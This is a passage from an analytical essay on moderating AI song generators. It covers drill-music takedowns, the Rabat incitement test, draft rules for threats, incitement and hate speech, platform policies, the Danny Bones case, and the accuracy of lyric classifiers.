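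Meta had also misunderstood the lyrics, taking a slang word for a gun to mean cannabis and a word for "shot" to mean "high". These errors made the verse seem less violent than it was, yet Meta still removed it, which suggests that the police warning influenced the decision more than the lyrics did.

In an earlier case, the Board had reached the opposite decision about a cartoon that implicitly compared ethnic Serbs to rats and alluded to a past military operation against them. Almost 400 people had reported the cartoon, and a casual viewer could see the hatred without help from the police, which is a sensible reason to treat the two cases differently.

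Meta's position was harder than the ruling suggests. It had to decide quickly after a warning about murders, without the months and two outside analyses of the lyrics that the Board had. The full track stayed on streaming services and the Board saw no sign that it had caused violence, but Meta could not have known that in January. The Board accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the clip.

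The wider pattern is more worrying. From June 2021 to May 2022, the police made 992 requests about music to social media and streaming companies, and all of them concerned drill, even though plenty of other genres also have lyrics about killing people. Of these requests, 879 led to removals. Only 28 concerned Meta's platforms, and 24 of those led to removals. The police supplied these corrected figures after the ruling.

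Later police figures for YouTube are hard to reconcile, perhaps because they count different things. In response to a freedom of information request, the Metropolitan Police (2025) reported 101 referrals of drill or rap videos in 2020/21, 367 in 2022/23 and 68 from April to December 2024. DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* cites an earlier police disclosure of 1,825 requests to YouTube in one year. In both disclosures, platforms removed the music in more than 80 per cent of cases. The Financial Gazette reports that the police insist platforms make their own decisions, but platforms that agree this often may be exercising little independent judgement.

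### The six Rabat factors, in court and in a song generator

The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), contains the best-known test for deciding when hatred against a nationality, race or religion becomes criminal incitement. The test has six parts, and a statement should count as a crime only if it meets all six (Faith4Rights, 2022). Media Defence's *Module 6* explains that the intent part requires the speaker to advocate hatred and mean to incite, so merely circulating hateful material is not enough.

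| Factor | What a court can learn | What a song generator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the social and political situation | Recent violence, the history of the song, and the place where somebody played it | The date and perhaps the user's country, but not where the song will play |
| Speaker: standing with the audience | Whether followers listen to this person and have obeyed him before | An account, possibly new and under a false name, with no reputation to assess |
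| Intent | Testimony, private messages and conduct | The request, the rejected versions and every edit, including who wrote each line |
| Content and form: how direct the words are, and their style | The words, performance and video, with experts to explain slang | The lyrics and recording, but no stage show or later video |
| Extent: reach and size of the audience | How many people heard it, where and how often | Nothing before publication; afterwards its own play count, but not copies elsewhere |
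| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | Whether listeners had the mood and means to act, and whether anyone did | Whether the lyrics give a place and a date, and almost nothing about the listeners |

A company can't simply apply this test before publication, because a song has no audience at that stage. No song could meet all six parts, so the filter would never block anything. The Rabat experts were deciding when a state may punish someone. Declining to make a song for a user is much less severe than punishment, so a company can reasonably use a lower threshold. Similarly, the Oversight Board does not always require imminent violence before Meta may remove a post, though it does want solid evidence of a credible threat.

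The operator of a music generator may have better evidence of intent than a court, because it can see the user's earlier requests. If a user asks for a sad song about an ex called Anna, then adds her surname, then her street, and finally asks for a more frightening last verse, those four requests show the user's intent quite clearly, whereas a judge who had only the finished recording would have to guess at it. The history can also help the user, since someone who has spent an hour making a racist narrator more ridiculous is probably writing satire.

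But the company should look at this song's history and be very wary of using the user's other songs against him. Forty earlier horrorcore tracks show that he likes horrorcore, and treating them as evidence that he is dangerous repeats what the prosecutors did with Broadnax's notebook. The company should consider any previous threats against Anna, however, because they concern the same real woman.

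### Four requests

A **murder ballad** in which a prisoner sings about the sweetheart he drowned is an easy case. The victim is invented, the killing is over, nobody urges the listener to do anything, and the genre is centuries old. The filter should let it through without sending it to a reviewer. A rule against real names would be too crude. The Kingston Trio's biggest hit, "Tom Dooley", is about a real murder in North Carolina in 1866, and naming a woman killed that long ago frightens nobody. But the filter should stop the ballad if the user swaps in a living woman's name and street.

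Suppose a user asks for a satirical music-hall number in which a racist blames immigrants for everything that goes wrong in his day, from the burnt toast to the rain, and finally locks himself out of his own house. Most of the individual lines are prejudiced, so a classifier that scores them one at a time may well block the song, even though the song as a whole makes a fool of the singer. The filter should allow it but check the chorus, because people will share the chorus without the verses. If the chorus is catchy abuse with no joke in it, it will work as a racist singalong on its own. The service could explain this and suggest moving the joke into the chorus.

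Calling a song satire is not enough. Alison Chabloz said that of her songs about the Holocaust, and their targets were survivors.

**A diss track about a schoolmate.** A 15-year-old gives a boy's full name and school and asks for a rap that destroys him. Trading insults in rhyme is an old and often friendly contest, and the two may be close friends, but the system cannot check whether the boy agreed to it. Verses about his haircut and bad goalkeeping are not threats. A verse about what will happen to him at the bus stop on Friday is a threat, even if the user thinks it is funny, because the boy has to take that bus. Sexual rumours would fall between the two, since they could seriously harm him without being a threat, hate speech or incitement.

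The sensible response is to leave out the surname and school, refuse to mention the bus stop, and keep the joke about his goalkeeping. Strangers who come across the track won't be able to find him, but his friends will still know who it is about, so the joke loses very little.

Suppose a user asks for a rousing marching song that tells the men of the town to meet at a particular refugee hostel on Saturday night and bring petrol. The filter should refuse because the song would have a real target, a time, a call to act and an audience that might act on it.

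The user may reply that the march is for a play about a mob, which could be true, since musicals need songs for their villains. A playwright can usually set the scene in an invented town and give the march to a named character, and the filter should then allow it. If the user insists on the real address and next Saturday's date, the explanation looks much weaker. A play about an actual attack, such as the 1992 riots outside the asylum seekers' hostel in Rostock, does need the real place, but the date is long past, and a human reviewer could approve the song in a few minutes.

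### Should intent decide?

One argument for judging by intent is that effects alone can't distinguish the woman who sings her ex-husband's voicemail from the man who left it. Her words are the same and may disturb a few listeners just as much, but only he did anything wrong. If artists had to answer for every foreseeable effect, they would have to write for their most literal and most violent listener, and no satire or murder ballad would be safe. Prejudice can also distort predictions of effect. Fried's readers thought a folk song more dangerous when it was labelled rap, and Meta accepted a police forecast of violence for which the Oversight Board could find no evidence. These problems may be why the Rabat experts asked for intent as well as a likelihood of harm, and why Maryland's judges must ask whether the artist meant the words.

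The first argument for judging only by foreseeable effect is that the threatened classmate is just as afraid if the singer is joking. Her fear is foreseeable, and the user could have prevented it by changing a name. Intent is also easy to fake. Anyone can type "this is satire", and a rule that accepted the claim would mostly protect people who had learned to make it. If the system wrote the verse, there may be no intent to find, but the classmate still gets the song. A company also has less reason than a court to consider intent, because it is only deciding whether to make a recording, not whether to send someone to prison.

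The second argument is stronger for deciding whether to block a song, provided that "foreseeable" means what a listener who knows the genre would take from it, not what the most nervous reviewer can imagine. That standard still protects most artists, because satire, quotation and character usually show in the work itself. The woman with the voicemail, for example, can make clear in the next line whose words they are. The standard will sometimes fail an artist whose irony is too subtle for anyone to notice, which is a real loss. Intent should count for more when the company is deciding whether to punish the user. It should close the account of a man who added the street himself after the system had left it out, but only offer a different song to a boy who asked for a joke and got a threat.

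## Writing the content rules and enforcing them

A designer can judge a single song, such as the murder ballad or the music-hall satire, by thinking it through, but a company has to judge thousands, so it needs written rules that different reviewers, or a program, will apply to the same song in the same way.

Until August 2026, Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2025) told users not to post content promoting violence, "including threatening behavior or glorifying harm". Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the prisoner's ballad glorifies harm, since one may hear a lovely tune about a drowning and the other a man about to hang for it. The guidelines did not define "glorifying", so neither reviewer could prove the other wrong.

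A rule is easier to apply if it names a category, lists the elements that must all be present, gives the exceptions for art and states the consequence. A first draft for a song generator might look like this:

| Category | Elements, all required | Exceptions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The song identifies a real, living person or group; the words state or clearly imply that somebody will seriously hurt them; a listener who knows the genre would take this seriously | Quoting a threat in order to condemn it; retelling a past attack | Refuse, and offer a version with an invented victim or without the violence |
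| Incitement | The song urges violence or another serious unlawful act; the target is real, whether one named hostel or any café; listeners could act on the words as they stand | Figurative calls; a character's speech in an invented or historical setting | Refuse, and offer a human review if the user says the song is for a play |
| Hate speech | The song is about people who share a protected characteristic; it compares them to vermin or treats them as less than human; the song as a whole endorses this | Satire that makes a fool of the speaker; quotation; reclaimed slurs; criticism of a belief or a policy | Suggest a rewrite, or refuse if nothing but abuse would remain |

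A reviewer can clear the ballad at the first element of the threat rule because the sweetheart is invented. If two reviewers still disagree about a song, they can identify the element they disagree on, so the company knows which wording to improve. The user's intent is not part of the threat rule, so a joke that listeners would take seriously still breaks it.

Rules with precise elements also miss some violations. A song might threaten a woman using a nickname that only her family knows, and a reviewer would reasonably decide that it identifies nobody. If she complains and shows that the nickname is hers, the company should apply the rule again with her evidence instead of defending its first decision.

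### What companies' rules say about fiction and satire

Suno dropped "glorifying harm" from its summary of banned content on 6 August 2026. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) instead list hate speech, "credible threats of violence", terrorism and graphic violence, among other things. This wording is more lenient towards murder ballads and boasts in drill, but "credible" could mean either that the user is likely to carry out the threat or that listeners would take it seriously. Reviewers can judge from the song whether listeners would take a threat seriously, but they can rarely know whether the user is likely to act on it, so they will miss real threats if the rule requires them to know this.

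The ban on graphic violence removes some of the new freedom, because a ballad that describes the drowning in detail may break the ban without threatening anyone. The summary has no exception for fiction or satire. Suno leaves the exact limits to a detailed policy on each subject, and whether such a ballad is allowed should be settled there.

Suno has also refused more than its published guidelines banned. A help page online in late 2025 warned that songs might not generate if they contained excessive profanity, derogatory terms or the names of well-known people. The guidelines at the time had no rule against swearing, so a user whose obscene break-up rap failed to generate could not have learned why by reading them.

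An earlier version of ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* forbade customers from generating anything that incites violence, promotes hate speech or is obscene. That clause made no exception for fiction, and it did not settle whether a musical that condemns a bigot could include a song in which he promotes hatred. The current terms keep the wording about violence and hate speech, and also apply it to publishing or distributing a song.

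Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* covers all the company's generative AI, including Lyria. It bans content that facilitates violence or hate speech. The word "facilitates" is helpful because it leaves room for songs that depict violence without helping anyone commit it, such as a ballad about a drowning. But the same list includes "the insulting of others", which, read literally, covers every diss track, even one between friends, and most satire of politicians.

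BandLab's *Community Guidelines* say much more about art. BandLab, a social network where musicians make and share recordings, sorts violations into tiers. It terminates accounts immediately for inciting violence. It removes hate speech and warns the user, then suspends repeat offenders. In the mildest tier, it leaves up content with mature themes, including the strong language common in some genres, but blurs it and restricts it to adults, so the obscene break-up rap would stay up.

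BandLab also allows people to use slurs about their own group, and it allows satire about hate if it is "respectful". That is a bad condition because good satire often isn't respectful. For example, a satirical character who blames immigrants for his burnt toast would be less funny if he were respectful. BandLab's rule on gore covers fiction as well as fact, and exempts only mild or fictional violence that is clearly artistic.

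SoundCloud's *Community Guidelines*, last amended in February 2024, still ban the "glorification" of violent acts. SoundCloud removes Nazi and ISIS content "without discussion" unless its purpose is clearly educational or journalistic. Unlike the exception in German law, this one doesn't cover art. The student scoring a film set in Berlin in 1933 would have to argue that her film is educational.

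The music company LANDR makes the opposite mistake. Its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* bans violent, hateful or harassing material "outside of fictional contexts". This protects murder ballads, but it also seems to protect a threat written as a fairy tale, in which a wolf visits a real classmate at her address. An exception for fiction needs a limit, and the simplest one is that the story must not identify a living person as the victim.

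### Danny Bones, four platforms and four decisions

In March 2026 four large platforms reached different decisions about an AI performer called Danny Bones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) describes him as a white-nationalist rapper who exists only as AI-generated sound and video, created by an anonymous British collective called the Node Project. His songs complain about immigration, taxes and poverty, and one suggests that immigration is a deliberate plot. In one video he wears military gear labelled as that of a mass deportation unit. In another, an Asian man says "We are here", Bones replies that it won't be for long, and the video cuts to Bones throwing a man to the ground and deporting him.

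The far-right party Advance UK paid the Node Project to make its main video for a by-election in Manchester in February. The soundtrack was the instrumental from a Bones track, so checking lyrics would not have detected it. By March his four songs had more than 250,000 streams on Spotify, and short clips of them had more than 2.7 million views on other platforms. The Bureau's reporters then told the platforms what they had found.

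TikTok banned the account for breaking its rules on hateful content. The ban protected Muslim and Asian users from clips that TikTok had been showing to millions of people, and TikTok no longer had to judge each new video. The ban also removed whatever the account had posted about taxes and poverty, which presumably broke no rule.

Instagram took down several videos under Meta's hate speech policy and left the Node Project's account open. Removing only those videos fits the offence better and kept lawful political songs available, but it also let the project keep its audience for the next video.

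YouTube left the videos up and labelled them as synthetic. This informed viewers that Bones was not a real man without restricting anyone's speech. But the label corrects only the deception. Knowing that a video is synthetic does little to comfort a Muslim viewer who watches a masked man deport people like him.

Spotify's human reviewers decided that the tracks did not break its rules, and the artist stayed eligible for payment. Spotify avoided removing songs for their politics, but it may have paid the people who made them.

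These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the most violent scenes were in the videos and Spotify was judging the songs. A company that runs a song generator is in Spotify's position, because it has the lyrics and the recording but not any video made later. Under the draft rules above, the company would probably have allowed a song whose lyrics accuse opponents of attacking the nation's heritage.

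In August, *Revealed* (Williamson, Childs and Webb, 2026) named the founders as Denver Bamber, a music producer who works mainly with Black British rappers, and Theo Blackledge, an animator. Bamber described the lyrics as "deliberately provocative political art". He defended one song's line about whether Jews or Freemasons run the world by saying that it is a question. That is a weak defence, since a question can spread an old conspiracy theory as well as a statement can.

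The draft hate speech rule would miss this line too, because the line doesn't call anyone vermin. BandLab bans "harmful conspiracies against protected groups", and the draft needs to cover similar content, such as claims that a protected group secretly controls or plots against everyone else. With that change, the company could ask for a rewrite of one line without treating every song about immigration as hate speech.

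By then Bones had more than half a million Spotify streams. In early August Instagram deleted both of the project's accounts, which by the project's own count had nearly 100,000 followers, and TikTok banned it again. The project said payment processors were dropping it too. It stayed on X and told followers there that the cancellation was "organised and orchestrated". The bans cut Bones off from a large audience but also gave it a grievance to use in its publicity.

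### Choosing between a refusal, a rewrite and a suspension

Refusing before generation is the safest way to handle a song that breaks one of the draft rules, because no recording exists yet. It can also cause the user little inconvenience if the service offers an alternative, such as returning the harmless verses of the schoolmate's diss track. The service should show the user each change, since songwriters won't want a machine to alter their words without telling them. Deleting a line is also legally safer than writing a new one, because the ruling on Meta's scam adverts suggests that a company may be held responsible for language its own model adds.

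Restricting who can hear a song suits work that might mislead strangers but does its maker no harm, such as a first draft of the music-hall satire that doesn't yet have the joke in its chorus. In late 2025 songs on Suno were "link only" by default, so only people with the link could hear them, and staff could ask a user to return a public song to that setting. Suno warned in its 2025 guidelines that link-only songs are not private and that nobody can take back a link after sharing it. The setting therefore doesn't stop a threat, because the man with the grudge only needs to send the link to one person.

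A service can stop recommending a published song, which is milder than removing it because people who want to hear the song can still find it. Broderick McDonald, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the Bureau that platforms can also add warning labels or stop a song from earning money. These options suit songs like the Dutch one against asylum centres.

In August 2026 Spotify announced a large-scale version of this for AI performers. An "AI Persona" badge marks profiles whose name and pictures appear to present a photorealistic, AI-generated artist. By default, Spotify leaves these artists out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, though listeners who follow one can still receive the music. Artists can declare themselves, but Spotify also reviews profiles that reach a certain audience size. The badges were in use by October, when Spotify also announced that it had removed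 more than 75 million spam tracks (Stereogum, *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”*, 2026).

Danny Bones looks like the kind of profile the badge is for, but Spotify applies it because of the artist's identity, whatever the songs are about. An invented singer of lullabies also loses recommendations, while a racist artist who is a real person keeps them. Spotify's policy may reduce the reach of some hateful AI songs, but it can't replace a rule against hateful content.

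Removal applies to published songs that break a rule. Companies often find and remove copies automatically too, which can quickly repeat a mistaken decision. Meta's matching system removed another 112 posts of the Chinx (OS) drill track after a decision that the Oversight Board later reversed. For anything less urgent than a threat or a call to attack, a company could reasonably wait for the appeal before searching for copies.

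Suspensions usually follow repeated violations. BandLab suspends accounts that collect too many strikes, and SoundCloud may do so after more than two written warnings. Suno may give a first offender only a warning. Users of song generators often make many takes of one song, and someone could lose their account in an afternoon if each take counted as a strike. The service should count those takes as one violation, unless the user put back a name or address that it had removed.

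### Reasons and appeals

A notice that a song "violates our guidelines" doesn't help a songwriter fix it. A useful notice might name the category, the line and what the songwriter can do: "The second verse gives a real person's street and says the singer will hurt her there. You can remove the street and the threat, or ask a person to review this."

The usual objection to telling users exactly why a song was blocked is that it helps abusive users get their songs through. Cautious companies worry about this more than they should with threats, because a user who removes the victim and the violence to satisfy the rule also removes the harm. The objection is stronger for hate speech, because a user can swap an obvious insult for a coded one. Even then, a notice can quote the line and name the rule without explaining how the filter found it.

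SoundCloud promises a statement of reasons and a chance to dispute a suspension. Suno reviews appeals against action on a user's content or account, and BandLab invites users to write to it. Neither Suno's nor BandLab's guidelines set a deadline for responding, which matters if the song is needed by a certain date, such as for a wedding or an election.

Appeals should also cover refusals, because a company may not learn of a false block any other way. A different reviewer should hear the appeal, with access to the whole song and its drafts, and the company should not impose permanent penalties until the appeal is decided. If a song is about a real classmate, she needs a right of appeal too, in case the first reviewer decides that it is only a story.

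### Songs beyond the company's reach

These rules have no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model such as YuE2 on their own computer. If they remove any filter that came with it, nothing blocks their requests, and they have no account to lose. Someone refused by an ordinary service may also just switch to another. The Bureau's reporters made tracks in the style of Danny Bones within minutes, using widely available tools. Refusing is still worthwhile, because some people who write a threat in anger won't bother to install a model.

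A company has some influence over businesses that use its technology. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) also applies to people who reach its models through a reseller or another company's app. A finished song is harder to control. Udio managed it in October 2025 by removing downloads under a copyright settlement with Universal Music, so songs made on Udio had to stay in its app. Subscribers were furious, according to Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). The same restriction would keep a hateful song from spreading, but confining every harmless song to the app is far too broad a way to stop a few hateful ones.

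After a song leaves the generator, the next check is usually at a streaming service, and these services' policies on AI music in general differ. Bandcamp has banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI since January 2026, according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). Deezer labels fully AI-made tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations (The Fader, 2026). Apple Music relies on disclosure instead of detection (Giella, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, 2026), so its tags depend on people being honest.

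Within months, Tidal has gone from labelling recordings made wholly with AI to banning them. Its *AI Policy* previously allowed the labelled recordings but paid no royalties on them. On 24 November 2026 the company announced that from 9 December it will reject such recordings and start deleting those it already has. Its stated reason is that artists should not find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for".

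*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the tracks delivered to Tidal over 90 days were wholly AI-made. Tidal's catalogue holds about 27 million such tracks, 94 per cent of them from Suno. Since 96 per cent had no plays in three months, listeners would lose very little if those unplayed tracks were deleted.

Mistakes could harm musicians more. Ircam Amplify, which supplies the detector, claims a false positive rate below 0.02 per cent. Since 27 million tracks are 6.3 per cent of the catalogue, Tidal must have about 400 million others, and an error rate of 0.02 per cent would wrongly flag around 80,000 of them. The true number may be much lower, but the musicians affected would need a way to appeal. Tidal offered one under its earlier policy for recordings it had wrongly labelled as AI.

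Tidal's ban will remove many hateful AI songs along with the harmless ones, including some that people made at home, if the detector recognises the model. But Tidal accepts AI-assisted tracks and takes no action against AI-written compositions. If a person sings hateful lyrics that a chatbot wrote, the ban doesn't cover the song, so Tidal has to judge it by what the words mean.

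## Checking the lyrics and the finished recording

A large song service receives far more songs than its staff could listen to, so software has to apply the written rules to most of them. Because the request and the lyrics are text, a company can check them with a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained on labelled lyrics, or a language model given the company's policy along with the song. It makes sense to run the cheapest tool first, but a song that passes it should still go on to the next one, because the hymn about the refugee hostel contains no forbidden word and would pass a word list. The recording then needs separate checks.

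### Word lists

A word-list program flags a song if its lyrics contain any word on the list, regardless of who is speaking, to whom or why. *Comparing Automated Methods to Detect Explicit Content in Song Lyrics* (Fell, Cabrio and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Hyojin Chin and colleagues tried this on Korean lyrics in 2018, the list reached an F1 score of 61 per cent and trained classifiers reached 78 to 80 per cent. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged songs that deserved the flag, with recall, the share of songs deserving a flag that got one. It is low if either is low.

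Fell and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 179,391 English songs, 9.9 per cent of which the streaming service Deezer had tagged as explicit. They compiled their word list automatically, dividing each word's frequency in explicit songs by its frequency in clean ones. They kept the 32 words with the highest ratios, leaving out very rare and very common words. They then tested the list and several classifiers on songs they had set aside. Each figure below is the average of the score for explicit songs and the score for clean ones, in per cent.

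| Method | What it uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every song clean | Nothing | 45.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Word list | 32 words, any one of which is enough | 78.3 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Weighted word list | 128 words, some counting for more than others | 76.2 | 81.5 | 78.5 |
| All words and word pairs | About 929,000 of them | 75.6 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| Convolutional neural network | Words and short phrases in order | 81.2 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
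| BERT, an early language model | Words in context | 84.4 | 73.7 | 77.7 |

The word list came within 2.3 points of the best neural network and almost matched BERT, which has 110 million parameters. But BERT was at a disadvantage because the researchers limited it to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per song. It therefore never processed the end of a long song, where murder ballads often show the murderer being hanged.

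The averages make every method look better than it is, because clean songs are common and easy to recognise. For explicit songs alone, the word list had an F1 score of 58.9 per cent and the best network had 63 per cent.

About half of the 32 words on the list were rap slang, and a few, such as "homie" and "rapper", are inoffensive. Hip-hop made up about 5 per cent of the collection, but a third of the hip-hop songs were explicit, so words typical of the genre counted as evidence that a song was explicit. The filter would flag a harmless rap about an old friend. Older songs cause a different problem. Fell and colleagues mention a Johnny Cash Christmas song in which a cock crows, and a list made today might well include the word "cock".

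They also examined 13 songs that the neural network had classified as explicit with high confidence and the list had missed. Four contained swear words that weren't on the list. In five, the violence or sex came from the context, and no single word was offensive. The other four seemed to have the wrong tag, in three cases apparently because the whole album had been tagged.

Respelled words can get past text filters, especially word lists. Word lists are a poor basis for blocking a song outright, but they are still useful for picking out songs for a better check, since they cost almost nothing to run and a reviewer can see at once which word caused the flag.

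### Classifiers and the labels they learn from

A trained classifier can consider many words together, and newer ones also consider word order and context. But a classifier can only learn the distinctions people made when they labelled its training examples, and labels for songs are often poor.

The music industry's "explicit" tag is the easiest label to obtain, but record companies apply it voluntarily and its meaning varies. Fell and colleagues report that the American guidelines cover strong language, violence, sex and drugs, and that the British ones also cover racist, homophobic and misogynistic language. A classifier trained on the British tag would group a racist singalong with the obscene break-up rap.

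Many songs with explicit content also lack the tag. In *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (2026), a language model found some explicit sexual content in 623 of about 1,260 songs, but only 167 of them had Spotify's explicit tag. The comparison is rough because the model counted even a little sexual content, while the tag depends on information from rights-holders and has no public definition. Still, a company that used every untagged song as a clean example would train its classifier on many mislabeled songs.

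Researchers can avoid the tag by labelling songs themselves, but that takes time and keeps the samples small. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained a GPT model on 100 Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs. An expert had labelled half of them sexually explicit and listed the relevant phrases, including slang and double meanings that no dictionary would contain. After a first test, the researchers corrected the model's mistakes, then tried it on 30 new songs, 15 of them explicit. They report 87 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent precision.

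We can calculate the recall from those two figures. An accuracy of 87 per cent on 30 songs means 26 correct answers. Perfect precision means that the model flagged no clean songs, so it got all 15 of those right. The other 11 correct answers were explicit songs, so the model caught 11 of the 15 explicit songs and missed four, for a recall of 73 per cent.

The perfect precision is also less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that wrongly flagged 18 per cent of clean songs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 15.

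On another set of songs, the model agreed with the expert only 59.2 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent for ordinary ChatGPT. The paper reports a difference of about 14 points, but that figure compares one model's rate of agreement with the other's rate of disagreement, and the real difference is four points. The set is supposed to contain 50 songs, but the percentages fit 49, with 29 correct answers against 27. If so, the specially trained model got only two more songs right. Together, the two sets give 55 correct answers out of 79, or 70 per cent, which is probably a fairer summary of the model than the 87 per cent in the abstract.

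All of this depends on one expert's opinion of what counts as explicit. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, tested whether people agree. Their dataset covers 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds from 397 Punjabi songs. Four native speakers used the lyrics, video and sound to mark each segment as toxic or not, with eight categories of toxic content. They labelled 705 segments, or 29.4 per cent, as toxic. The researchers deliberately included songs about violence, drugs and gangs, so this figure is not an estimate of how much Punjabi music is toxic.

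Most segments have a label from only one person. All four people labelled 158 segments, and their agreement on whether a segment was toxic had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable for song lyrics, but native speakers with shared written guidelines still disagreed fairly often. A classifier trained on their labels will reflect those disagreements, so it makes little sense to expect it to be more reliable than the people.

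| Category | Share of toxic segments | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 76.5% | 0.64 |
| Gang references | 32.2% | 0.50 |
| Drugs | 18.9% | 0.75 |
| Profanity | 8.8% | 0.84 |
| Misogyny | 2.8% | 0.67 |
| Hatred based on caste | 0.3% | About 0 |
| Hatred based on religion | None | Impossible to calculate |

People agreed most about profanity, but it appeared in fewer than one in eleven toxic segments, and a word list can find it anyway. The dataset is of very little use for detecting hate speech. Only two segments attack people for their caste and none for their religion, so nobody could use it to train or test a classifier for religious hatred.

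The short segments also work badly for some songs. Someone labelling only the first 30 seconds of the music-hall satire would hear the prejudice but miss the joke.

### Violence in a song and incitement by a song

None of these studies set out to detect incitement. Chin, Fell and their colleagues looked for explicit songs, and Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán looked for sexual ones. *Positive and Risky Message Assessment for Music Products* (2023) describes classifiers that rate lyrics for violence, substance use and sex, among other things. Kaur and colleagues mention incitement only as one reason for marking a segment as severe, alongside graphic content and named targets. Their violence category includes lyrics that describe a killing as well as those that threaten one.

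A classifier trained on that category would probably flag both the murder ballad and the hymn, and it might well score the ballad higher because the killing takes up more of the song. In that case, no threshold would block the hymn without also blocking the ballad. A company that wants to detect incitement has to collect its own examples, with equal numbers of songs that urge listeners to attack someone and violent songs that don't.

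The examples should also include threats in gentle language, since a filter designer may otherwise assume that dangerous songs sound angry. In the Punjabi dataset, 70 per cent of toxic segments had a positive mood overall, compared with 64 per cent of non-toxic ones. People often disagreed about mood, so the difference may mean nothing, but the results give no reason to assume that cheerful songs are safe.

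### Language models that receive a written policy

A language model can apply written instructions without first training on thousands of labelled songs. Music Arena checks users' requests this way, using GPT-4o with instructions that prohibit references to copyrighted music and allow swearing in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme.

A word list can't apply the rule about swearing, because the same word may be acceptable in a metal song but not in a nursery rhyme. A classifier could learn the rule, but would need many labelled examples from each genre. The language model can already roughly distinguish what is normal in each, and the site's operators could change the rule by editing a sentence in its instructions.

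The same step also prepares the request for the generators. GPT-4o classifies whether the user wants singing, and a request for a folk song about a cat with a name counts as a request for lyrics. A commercial filter could use the same classification to send songs with words to a lyrics check and instrumentals straight to the audio checks.

Kim and colleagues do not report how often the check makes mistakes. The check also covers only the request, although GPT-4o then writes full lyrics for some of the generators. A harmless request can produce a nasty verse, so a company should also check the lyrics after the model writes them. Asking what is typical of a genre is also risky, because a model that associates rap with danger may judge it more harshly, as people do.

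AI companies have also built models for applying policies. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge a text against a policy written by the developer and explain their reasoning. A developer can therefore change its rules and apply them the same day, without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything.

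How well any of these models works depends heavily on the quality of the policy. Music Arena's ban on "culturally insensitive themes" gives a model or a human reviewer little guidance. The draft rules for a song generator would work better because each consists of separate elements. The company could give the model the title, the complete lyrics and the threat rule, and ask it whether the song meets each element. The model should quote the lines that support each answer.

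How the hate speech rule applies to the music-hall number depends on whether the song as a whole endorses the prejudice, and a model with the complete lyrics can take the locked door into account.

A language model still lacks facts that aren't in its input, such as whether a woman called Anna lives on the street named in the second verse. The policy therefore needs a rule for cases where nobody knows. A sensible default is to treat a full name with an address as real until the user shows otherwise. The model may also give different answers to the same song on different days, and its explanation may sound neat but have little to do with how it reached its decision. Reviewers hearing an appeal should therefore examine the song before reading the model's reasons.

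### What the lyric sheet leaves out

Even a perfect lyrics check covers only the words the system was supposed to sing. Udio lets users choose how closely the singing follows the lyrics they supply. Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025) set this control to 100 per cent when they made test songs for *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, so that the system would sing the words without major changes. At lower settings, the recording can presumably be quite different from the approved lyrics.

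The recording also contains things that don't appear in the lyrics. The singer may sound like a child or a well-known politician. Gunfire behind a verse about a real person can make it more frightening. An operator in Germany also needs software that recognises banned melodies.

Delivery is harder to judge. For *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 32,561 clips of English speech and recorded whether the harm in each came from the words or from how the speaker said them. The table gives their counts.

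| Source of the harm | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Delivery only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| No harm | 16,329 |

The figure for delivery makes tone look as important as wording partly because of how the researchers made the clips. They had GPT-4o write sentences that were harmless on paper, then used a speech generator to voice them in characters likely to sound threatening or suggestive. The clips show that tone alone can do harm, but not how often it does.

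The researchers found consistent examples of harm through delivery alone only for sarcasm, horror and sexual content. They found no stable pattern for violence or discrimination, so there is little reason to think software could recognise a hate song by its tone if the words were innocent. Treating sarcasm as toxic would also suppress satire, because a sarcastic voice is often how the listener knows the singer doesn't mean it. Treating horror as toxic would cause a similar problem, since a ghost story is supposed to sound sinister.

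Ba and colleagues trained a detector on these clips and improved accuracy by 13 per cent, in relative terms, over the best competing detector. But the clips contain only speech, and the detector relies on pitch and rhythm, which change when a singer holds notes and follows a tune, so it may not work on singing.

### Turning singing back into text

The simplest way to check a recording is to transcribe it and put the transcript through the same lyrics check. The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words sung. If the transcript of a 200-word song has ten wrong words, six missing and four added, the rate is 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent.

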